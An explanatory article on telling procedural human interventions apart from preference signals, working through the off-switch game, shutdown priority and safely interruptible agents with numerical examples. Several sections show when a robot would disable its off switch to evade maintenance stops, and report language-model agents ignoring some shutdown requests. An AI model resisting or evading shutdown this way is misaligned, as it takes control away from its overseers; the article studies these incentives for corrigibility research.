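# Telling procedural human interventions apart from expressions of preference

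## What an intervention does and does not tell a learning system

In AI research, a human intervention is any act that stops, overrides or changes what an AI system is doing. For example, a driver might take the wheel back from a self-driving car, or a shopper might cancel an order that a web agent, a program that clicks through websites on a user's behalf, was about to place. Many systems learn from interventions. Their designers expect people to step in when something has gone wrong, so a log of interventions should show what people want the system to avoid.

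But people also intervene when nothing has gone wrong. An accountant doing an audit freezes a bookkeeping program on the last day of the quarter so that the ledger doesn't change while she compares it with the bank statements. A gardener switches off a robot mower on the first Monday of the month to change its blades as scheduled maintenance. A tester on a red team, a group that a company pays to attack its own product, may cancel a chatbot's refund halfway through to find out whether the chatbot obeys. A cleaner backs into an emergency stop by accident. A compliance rule at a bank may require a clerk to take over every transfer above 10,000 dollars, including those the software was handling correctly.

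All five interventions are procedural, meaning that something other than the quality of the system's behaviour caused them. A person makes an evaluative intervention because they judge the behaviour to be wrong, or worse than an alternative. Had the accountant frozen the program after watching it book the same invoice twice, her intervention would have been evaluative. The log might show the same freeze at 4:40 in the afternoon in both cases. A system that learns from the log can then assign the freeze to the wrong cause, an error called misattribution here. It can mistake the audit for a complaint and start avoiding end-of-quarter bookkeeping, which nobody objected to, or mistake the complaint for routine procedure and keep booking invoices twice.

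No single literature covers this distinction, and the two terms are not standard, but researchers describe the problem under other names. Some treat whatever their model of people cannot explain as noise, meaning random error in human choices. Others speak of model misspecification, meaning that the learner's assumptions about people are systematically false. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, when the robot's software has no variable for distance to the table. They point out that the usual methods select an explanation from those available without checking whether any of them is right. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference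 Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affected a person's choice but is missing from the data.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has no clear category for procedural stops. It sorts feedback along nine dimensions, the first of which is the person's intent, and lists four intents that it calls exhaustive: to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or none. The "none" category covers facial expressions, gaze and other reactions that people do not control. The accountant's freeze fits none of the four, because she acted deliberately but was not trying to tell the program anything. The framework does have room for the context of a piece of feedback, which could include the reason for a stop, but somebody would have to think of collecting it.

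Logs of real use contain interventions with different causes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people did web tasks together with an agent, and examined why people intervened. Sometimes the agent had clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop. Sometimes it had gone against a preference, occasionally one the user had not stated until then, such as a brand of toothpaste. In other cases the user solved a captcha, dealt with a page that had not loaded properly, or took control as a precaution in a task that had gone badly before. Solving the captcha is close to procedural, because the website requires a human whatever the agent does. The precaution is harder to classify, because it reflects a judgement of the agent but not of what the agent was doing at that moment. When Guo and colleagues trained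 models to predict interventions, the labels recorded only whether the user intervened at each step, not why.

### How systems learn from what people do

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and engineers train a learning system to make that number as large as possible. Writing a reward function by hand is hard for messy tasks, so engineers often infer the one that best explains what people do. When the data are choices between outputs, such as two chatbot answers, they train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer and use it as the reward function.

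Working backwards takes an assumption about how wants turn into acts. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, adopt, the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

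Here r(c) is the reward of the option, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly reward influences the choice. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β approaches infinity, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. If two options differ in reward by one point, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. This is called the Boltzmann model, after a formula from physics. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about someone who falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Most reward models are based on its two-option case.

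The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes through β, but this does not properly account for audits and accidents. Under the model, a person sometimes stops a good action by mistake, but the probability of this falls exponentially as the action gets better. An audit stops a superb action as often as a mediocre one. A learner that meets frequent stops of a superb action will therefore wrongly lower either its estimate of the action or β. If it lowers β, it concludes that the person hardly knows what she wants, and so learns less from every other choice she makes.

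Even when an intervention is evaluative rather than procedural, a learning system can be wrong to attribute it to the action in progress at the moment of the takeover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best action available, was nearly identical whether or not people took over. People took over after the robot had stalled or slipped back for a while, and their own corrections were often poor. Eight participants is a small sample, but a simulated person built to take over after such lapses in progress produced the same ranking of six learning algorithms as the real participants did.

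Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, with some justification, that most work studies the content of a correction and neglects the decision to intervene. They treat that decision as a judgement that the robot needs help. But they also report that in one of their earlier experiments, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot looked more competent.

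### One stop, three conclusions

What a system can infer from being stopped depends on why it was stopped. Suppose that 10% of a system's actions are unwanted, and that the people watching it stop 90% of the unwanted actions and, by mistake, 2% of the good ones. If someone stops the system, the probability that the action was unwanted is about 83%.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the probability that an action is unwanted and draws a stop, and divide it by the total probability of a stop:

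P(unwanted | stop) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.108 ≈ 83%.

A single stop has moved the probability from 10% to 83%, and a learner would be right to change its behaviour.

Now add a procedure that stops the system 10% of the time, whatever the system is doing. An unwanted action goes through only if the person misses it and the procedure leaves it alone, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so an unwanted action meets a stop 91% of the time. A good action goes through with probability 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 and meets a stop 11.8% of the time. Then

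P(unwanted | stop) = (0.91 × 0.1) / (0.91 × 0.1 + 0.118 × 0.9) = 0.091 / 0.1972 ≈ 46%.

The people are as attentive as before, and the action is now more likely good than bad.

Finally, let the learner know that this particular stop was a scheduled audit. The audit had the same 10% chance of arriving during an unwanted action as during a good one, and once it arrives the stop is certain:

P(unwanted | stop, audit) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%.

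That is where the learner started. The stop has taught it nothing about the action.

The three cases differ in how much more likely a stop is when the action is unwanted than when it is good. The ratio is 45 to 1 when only people issue stops, about 7.7 to 1 when stops from the unseen procedure are mixed in, and 1 to 1 for a known audit.

The drop from 46% to 10% is an example of explaining away. When an event has two possible independent causes, learning that one was present lowers the probability of the other. Conversely, if the learner finds out that no procedure was running, the probability rises from 46% back to 83%. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measure the effect as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. In the example, this is 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73.

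Studies of human reasoning commonly find that people explain away too little. Among the 48 students whose answers Dettki and colleagues used for comparison, the gap was only about 0.1. Their puzzles gave no base rates, so there was no correct number, and the two gaps can't be compared directly. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports that 27 of 30 language models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people did. Adding irrelevant text to the puzzles weakened the effect in many models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. These models were of the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the puzzles were tidy and named both causes. A model that doesn't know about the audit can't use it to explain the stop.

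The third calculation depends on the audit being scheduled. An audit prompted by a customer complaint is itself a sign of trouble. Suppose such audits occur during 30% of unwanted actions and 10% of good ones. The probability that the action was unwanted is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. A learner that dismisses the stop as routine would miss this evidence.

Whether more data corrects the error depends on how often the procedure stops a given kind of action. Suppose a learner that doesn't know about procedures sees the same good action many times. Each stop multiplies its odds that the action is unwanted by 45, and each uninterrupted run divides them by almost ten. If random audits stop one run in ten, the uninterrupted runs eventually outweigh the stops, provided that the system counts those runs and does not learn from interventions alone. Once about 37% of runs are stopped, the stops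 outweigh the uninterrupted runs. The bank's rule stops every transfer above 10,000 dollars, so there are no uninterrupted runs to offset the stops, and the learner grows more certain over time that large transfers are unwanted.

### Does every stop express a preference?

It is possible to object that the whole distinction is confused. Whoever orders an audit wants the audit. The gardener wants sharp blades, and the bank wants a human eye on large sums. On this view a procedural stop expresses a preference as surely as an angry one does, and a learner is right to treat it as such. (Accidents are the exception, since nobody wanted the cleaner to hit the button.)

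In their reward-rational choice framework, Jeon and colleagues treat nearly any human behaviour towards a robot as a choice that roughly maximises reward, often from options that nobody spelled out. To interpret a behaviour, the learner needs the set of options that the person had and a "grounding function", which translates each option into a course of robot behaviour. For an off switch, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Pressing translates into everything the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still. Doing nothing translates into whatever the robot would have gone on to do. A press then means that the person prefers the first course to the second. Jeon and colleagues also want the robot to generalise from the press. If someone switches it off in a panic, it should conclude that what it was about to do has "a tragically low reward" and avoid it in future.

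They also treat a person's choice of the off switch over a gentler correction as evidence. In one simulation, a robot crosses a grid containing lava, and a simulated person can either correct its route or switch it off. When every available correction led through the lava, the person switched the robot off, and a learner that took account of the rejected corrections grew more confident that lava was bad. This benefit depended on the person having weighed the two options. When the simulated person picked between them at random and the learner assumed a considered choice, it formed badly mistaken beliefs and performed badly. Much like that random person, an accountant who orders a freeze at quarter's end because the audit calls for one has not weighed it against a correction.

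The objection is right that she has a preference, but it is about when the program runs, not how well it keeps the books. She wants it frozen on audit day and running again the next morning, though the bookkeeping is equally good on both days. Wanting to stop the program now doesn't give the system a reason to behave differently tomorrow, whereas disliking the behaviour that the stop interrupted would. A reward function with a term for "an audit is due" can represent both of her preferences. If the reward function scores only bookkeeping, the learner can fit the freeze only by giving the bookkeeping a lower score.

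In the framework's terms, the learner has the wrong set of options. The accountant was choosing between auditing today and skipping the audit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the effects of such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheap packet with more peanuts concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices. Many such errors were harmless in their simulations, and some helped. In the worst class, the robot assumes the person had a better option that she never had and misses others that she did have. It can then come to believe the opposite of the truth.

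Despite all this, reward-rational choice still works as a way to formulate the problem. The paper that introduced it acknowledges that it will not fit every kind of feedback, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The framework also cannot supply the list of options that the person actually had.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the cause

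Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, even a very clever learner cannot work out what a person wants by watching for longer. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which lists what the person does in every situation, and must recover R from it.

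Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores its input and always produces the same policy. A person's behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in each one.

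Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they give three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, each act for its own sake. In the third, the person hates everything they do and chooses it for that reason. Any sensible account of someone's wants also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both the wants and the way the person acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe every human bias in detail.

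The gardener switches off the robot mower on the first Monday of every month. He may dislike how it mows on those days, he may be content with the mowing and be following a maintenance schedule, or he may love the mowing and perversely cut it short. All three explanations fit the log perfectly, and will still fit it after years of the same pattern. In this framework, a procedure is part of the planner because it shapes what a person does without expressing a judgment of the machine.

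The very mild assumption that people mostly act in favour of what they want rules out the perverse gardener. It does not show whether dislike or a schedule explains the stops, since both are consistent with it. To separate those two, the learner needs a more specific assumption, for instance that maintenance follows the calendar regardless of how well the mower is cutting. The log can then help, because a stop that comes on the first Monday after good and bad mowing alike looks like maintenance, and one that comes on a Thursday just after the mower has run over the tulips does not. But the assumption about the calendar came from outside the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and suggest that people read one another's motives tolerably well because they already share a set of them.

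Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how accurate the added assumptions must be. They hold that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of error, and they work out mathematically which errors the standard models can contain before the inferred reward goes wrong. This is more hopeful than the impossibility result might suggest, because the model only has to be close enough, although someone still has to choose the model to start from.

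In the off-switch game, a formal model of a robot that can let a person turn it off or stop them from doing so, the robot has reason to allow the shutdown because the person's decision carries information about what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the premise that human overrides are informative as an engineering commitment, on the grounds that nobody can infer reward and rationality together from behaviour alone. Engineers who make this commitment must also decide which overrides it covers, which requires information from outside the stop itself, such as the maintenance calendar, the text of the rule, or a statement from the person who pressed the button.

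## A robot switched off for maintenance: the off-switch game

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals without being told what they are. They share one payoff, but only the person knows how it depends on what happens, so the machine has to infer this from what she does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give three principles for this: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. But when a technician switches the machine off to oil it, her behaviour reveals nothing about how well the machine was working.

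In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used an assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the objective once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The researchers asked whether a robot uncertain about its objective would still have that reason.

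### The game and its proof

Suppose a robot is considering trimming the hedge by the road, which is worth some amount U to its owner. The owner knows U but can't write it down for the robot, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. U may be negative, for instance if the owner is growing the hedge tall for privacy.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the owner, for example by disabling the off switch, and trim at once for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the owner, who then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

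Suppose the owner is rational, in the sense that she presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(U, 0) for short. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the two:

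Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. If the robot gives some probability to both signs of U, Δ is strictly positive. They compare this to a standard theorem about information, that a free and accurate report can't make a decision worse on average. Here the report is the owner's decision, which reveals the sign of U.

Let U be +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Trimming at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is 2 more because the owner would prevent the bad trimmings. A more confident robot still gains by waiting, but it gains less. At 99% confidence, trimming at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

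### A press that has nothing to do with U

The proof requires the owner's choice to be linked to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing her with lightning. Suppose a random event, rather than the owner, determines whether the robot goes ahead, and the probability of going ahead is p whatever U is. Waiting is then worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting is never worth more than the better of those two options. With p = 0.9, waiting is worth 5.4 and trimming at once is worth 6.

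Maintenance is a mixture of the two. The same switch sometimes carries the owner's opinion of the trimming and sometimes doesn't. To put this into the game, suppose that with probability q a technician is due to change the blades and will press the switch however good the trimming would be. Otherwise the owner decides as before. Waiting is now worth

(1 − q) × 8 + q × 0 = 8(1 − q),

and trimming at once is still worth 6. Waiting is better only while q is below 0.25. At q = 0.1 it is worth 7.2, and the robot leaves the switch alone. At q = 0.3 it is worth 5.6, and a robot that maximises this payoff disables the switch.

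Maintenance also changes what the robot should conclude from a press. A bad trimming always draws one, from the technician or from the owner, and a good trimming draws one with probability q. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | press) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

Without maintenance, the probability that a stop means the owner objected is 1. At q = 0.25, it is 0.5. A robot that uses the standard model in a garden with a technician will allow every stop, but half the time it will wrongly conclude that the owner dislikes a good trim. A robot that accounts for the technician draws the correct conclusion, but it has a reason to resist the switch once q exceeds 0.25.

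The threshold falls as the robot gets better at its job. It equals the expected loss from bad actions divided by the expected gain from good ones, which is 2 / 8 here. For the robot that is 99% sure of its trimming, the threshold is 0.1 / 9.9, so it has no reason to wait if the technician turns up slightly more than 1% of the time. A robot that expects its action to be bad doesn't have this problem. If the probabilities are reversed, so that U is +10 with probability 0.2, the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Waiting is worth 2(1 − q), which is more than 0 unless the technician is certain to come.

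These numbers treat a stopped trimming as lost for good, which overstates the loss from maintenance. If the robot can ask again the next day and the delay reduces the value by a tenth, a visit from the technician leaves 7.2 instead of 0, and waiting is the better choice at any q. But a game with more rounds can also make deference harder. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that the original game lasts only one round, so it doesn't account for a robot that stays off being unable to learn or act later.

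### Is a technician just an irrational owner?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did consider people who press the switch when they shouldn't. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They prove that if a robot is completely certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

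For a robot that is less than certain, they assume that its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and obtain

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action through, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. An override is a decision that reverses what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting because the person's choices depend on U. The second is what it would expect to lose by waiting if presses were unrelated to U. A maintenance procedure multiplies π by 1 − q. For a robot inclined to act, this makes the gain smaller and overrides more frequent, and both changes reduce its incentive to wait.

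Designers could try to offset this by making the robot less sure of itself, which raises σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding more uncertainty makes it defer more and achieve less, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of those two situations. With r₊ and r₋ for the probabilities of a correct decision, and e₊ and e₋ for the averages, waiting is worth

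P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × e₊ + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × e₋.

(The last term of the theorem should have 1 − r₋, as in the proof, rather than the printed r₋.) In the maintenance game, the "person" wrongly stops good actions with probability q and always stops bad ones, so r₊ = 1 − q and r₋ = 1. The formula gives 8(1 − q) again.

For a single decision, the reason good actions get stopped doesn't matter. The robot gets the same payoff whether its owner mistakenly stops one good trimming in four or a technician comes to switch it off one day in four. But the reason matters if the robot learns, because it could discover the cause of the technician's stops from a calendar, a van in the drive or a work order. If it finds out which days the technician comes, it can attribute the technician's presses to maintenance and treat the others as objections. It can't separate out the owner's mistakes this way if they are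 random. Watching the owner for longer improves its estimate of how often she errs, but doesn't reveal which presses were errors.

Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. They call this unrealistic and add that the robot in this version of the game never learns anyone's preferences. The technician illustrates their complaint, since she stops good trimmings without wanting a ruined hedge. Representing her as someone who wants the hedge ruined gives the right payoff but is useless for working out what she wants.

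Their own paper describes another case in which a machine mistakes rational behavior for error. If someone has to choose between two options that she finds incomparable, she may choose differently on different days. She is fully rational, but she looks unreliable to the machine. They prove that a machine with no uncertainty about her utility would then never defer to her. They propose letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

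### Why knowing the schedule is not enough

Suppose the robot has learned that the technician comes one day in four, and knows each morning whether she is coming that day. On ordinary days it waits, for a payoff of 8. On her days, waiting is worth 0 and trimming at once is worth 6, so it disables the switch before she arrives. Its average payoff rises to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. The robot now interprets every press correctly and evades those it knows are for maintenance.

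The payoff of 6 is wrong for maintenance days because it counts trimming with the technician's hand between the blades as no worse than trimming on any other day. If acting during maintenance causes a harm c, the payoff should include it. Trimming at once on the technician's days is then worth 6 − c, and the robot leaves the switch alone whenever c is greater than 6. A robot that doesn't know which day it is compares 8(1 − q) for waiting with 6 − qc for trimming at once. With q = 0.25 and c = 20, waiting is worth 6 and trimming at once is worth 1, so the robot waits.

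If c is greater than 10, even the best trimming is worse than none while the technician is at work. A rational owner with the same payoff would press the switch herself, and the original proof applies with U − c in place of U on those days.

Some procedures are harder to repair in this way. For example, a rule might require a signature before any trimming near the road. On a quiet morning, ignoring it may hurt nobody, so c would be close to 0. The designers would have to count the breach itself as a harm, and set that harm high enough to outweigh the benefit of trimming.

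Even with the right payoff, a robot can misinterpret a shutdown if it can't identify who pressed the switch. To decide whether to trim the same hedge next week, it also needs the reason for the shutdown.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the repaired game the people know about both the hedge and the maintenance, so the robot can safely leave the decision to them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version where the payoff depends on a hidden state of the world, and the person and the robot each see part of it. That state could include whether maintenance is due. They prove that if the person's observations contain everything relevant in the robot's, some optimal plan has the robot always wait for the person's decision. If the robot's observations contain everything in the person's, some optimal plan has it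 never wait.

Between these extremes, a machine may do best to bypass a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that deletes files and works on either the old version of the user's operating system or the new one. Only the user knows which version she has, only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on the old system is worth +3, and running new code on the new system is worth +5. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1.

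If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. Under the optimal plan, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user still says yes only on the new system, but the average payoff rises to 7/4. A user who knows the plan can infer from being asked that the code is new.

The assistant can defer less when the user knows more. Garber and colleagues show this with an example involving three versions of the operating system. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask her, and the payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one kind of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which a machine that knows less defers less, and one in which letting the machine send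 a single additional message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In the maintenance case, then, letting the technician announce "I've come for the blades" never lowers the best payoff that she and the robot could reach together, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot waits more often. Garber and colleagues assume that giving feedback doesn't reduce the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that both sides know its rules. The last assumption fails if the robot has no information about maintenance.

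### Making the stop command outrank the task

A robot that decides whether to obey can also decide wrongly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied robots that infer a person's goals, in a setting where programmers make a sign error in the reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the faulty robot ignores every instruction, including shutdown, and causes a loss of 50. This makes the expected payoff negative whatever the person does. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can achieve an expected payoff of 0.9. Carey argues for relying on one small, verified shutdown module because the alternative requires the robot's entire model of human values to be correct. A robot with such a module would also shut down for a technician without having to work out why she came. But it may still find a way to avoid the situations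 in which the command works, which would bring back the losses.

In December 2025 Benavoli and colleagues proposed treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. They describe each of the robot's possible actions by whether it shuts down and what it does about its task. The person's command is a separate variable that the robot can see. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown the person wants and never causes one she doesn't. They also want preferences about shutdown and about the task to be independent of each other.

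They prove that independence makes the total value a sum, with one part for the task and one for shutdown, and that the robot then behaves as required in every task only if the value of shutting down depends on the command. A bonus γ for obedience does this:

| | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants it running | task value + γ | task value |
| Person wants it off | task value | task value + γ |

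The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. With hedges worth between −10 and +10, a bonus of 21 is enough for one hedge but not for a whole street, and no finite bonus is enough for every possible workload. An infinite bonus makes all obedient plans equally good, so the robot can't choose between trimming well and trimming badly. Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot compares plans by obedience first and by task performance only to break ties. Nayebi (2026) likewise ranks deference above the task reward, and proves results about this design in the game with private information.

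A robot with this ordering lets the technician work. It needs no estimate of q, and nobody has to quantify the harm of trimming during maintenance. But the command variable records only whether the person wants the robot to stop, not why. If the robot never uses the command to update its estimate of the task's value, as independence suggests, it learns nothing about hedges from being stopped. That is correct when the technician stops it for maintenance, but wrong when the owner stops it because it has cut the hedge down to bare wood. The robot will obey her and do the same thing next week unless she complains in some other way.

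The proposal also assumes that people make mistakes about tasks but not about shutdown, on the grounds that the shutdown instruction is simple. This leaves out accidental shutdowns, such as when a cleaner backs into the emergency stop. The robot would still halt, which is usually the safe response, though Benavoli and colleagues note that the surroundings have to be ready for it. For example, an autopilot can safely switch off because a qualified pilot can take over.

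They advise against having the robot learn the command's priority from examples of people's choices. If the data omit the command, which is a case of hidden context, the robot learns whichever preference was more common. It will try to block shutdowns if most people in the data wanted it running, and try to cause them if most wanted it off.

### Recent work on shutdown

No extension of the off-switch game published by December 2026 appears to have the robot infer which of several possible causes led a person to press the switch. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether machines remain willing to accept shutdown when several of them interact. In the model that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines, an agent can make a press more or less likely, but the press has no cause that the agent could discover. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of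 Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it gives the person one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and maintenance is much more like a pause. But the robot assumes that she presses each button with a fixed probability, so it learns nothing about its work from either press.

The closest experiment is in *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and tested how seven language models responded. The requests came in six versions, including a plain instruction to stop and versions based on an emergency elsewhere in the company, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. The agents could check whether a request came from the operator.

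Most models nearly always stopped, but the stated circumstances made some difference. In all three sets of recordings, models disobeyed least when told that the task had been cancelled. In the set taken from real developers' conversations, they disobeyed 0.3% of these requests and 2.7% of plain instructions to stop. Agents that carried on after a message about an emergency usually questioned whether the message was genuine, while those that carried on after a "scheduled shutdown" usually put the task first. In a separate run without the means of checking, models disobeyed the budget warning 31% of the time on a set of command-line tasks, against 3% for a manager's order to halt. One model took the warning as a reason to finish quickly.

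The differences are hard to interpret because the requests also differ in wording and urgency. The "scheduled" request doesn't mention a schedule. None of the six plainly tells the agent that its work was bad, so Biyani and colleagues could not compare a complaint with a procedural request. They also measured only whether the agent stopped, not what it concluded about its work.

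## A warehouse robot carried in from the rain: safely interruptible agents

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in matters more to the robot's owner, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, someone has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside. After enough of these interruptions, the robot stops going out. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) used this example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* to ask how a system can keep learning its task without also learning from the interruptions.

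The shutdown is a procedural intervention. The robot was carrying its box well, and nobody would have shut it down on a dry day, but it recorded no reward for the trip.

### How the rain changes the robot's mind

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step it is in some state, such as "inside" or "outside". It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

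Orseau and Armstrong's robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in, 0.6 for sorting, and 0 for a trip that ends in a shutdown. This example treats a whole trip as one unit of work and ignores discounting. Going out is worth 1 if nobody interrupts. If half the trips end in a shutdown and the robot counts them, going out is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot chooses to sort, even though its owner never objected to the trips.

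*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a similar bias in an experiment. The learner started from an existing policy and had no additional reward to pursue, so it should have stayed as it was. But the training runs ended early in places, which was enough to make the policy drift towards avoiding interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

Armstrong had proposed one early remedy in 2015, compensating the agent for the reward it lost when interrupted. The warehouse robot would receive 1 for each trip interrupted by rain. Someone has to know the right amount, because a robot that received 1.5 each time it was carried inside would start to seek out rain.

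### Q-learning and Sarsa in the rain

Many learning algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry slightly towards what has just happened. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, do this almost identically:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

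Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In Q-learning, the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′, so the update uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong represent an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in the world. When someone presses the button, an "interruption policy" picks the actions, and the record looks afterwards as if the robot had decided to stop. So the robot has two actions outside: "carry", which earns a reward of 1, and "halt", which earns a reward of 0. Rain forces it to halt.

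Suppose both algorithms have learned in a dry spell that going out is worth 1. Let α be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. The robot goes out, which earns no reward in itself, and it starts to rain. Q-learning updates the value of going out to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 1, because it uses the value of the best action outside, which is still carrying. Sarsa updates it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 0.9, because it uses the value of the robot's actual next action, which was to halt. After five wet trips in a row, Sarsa's estimate is down to 0.59, and the robot stays in to sort. Over many trips, with α shrinking, Sarsa's estimate tends to 0.5 and Q-learning's to 1.

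Q-learning learns from the shutdown only that halting earns no reward, which is true. Sarsa needs a small change to do the same. In the variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. The robot's policy outside is to carry, so going out keeps its value of 1.

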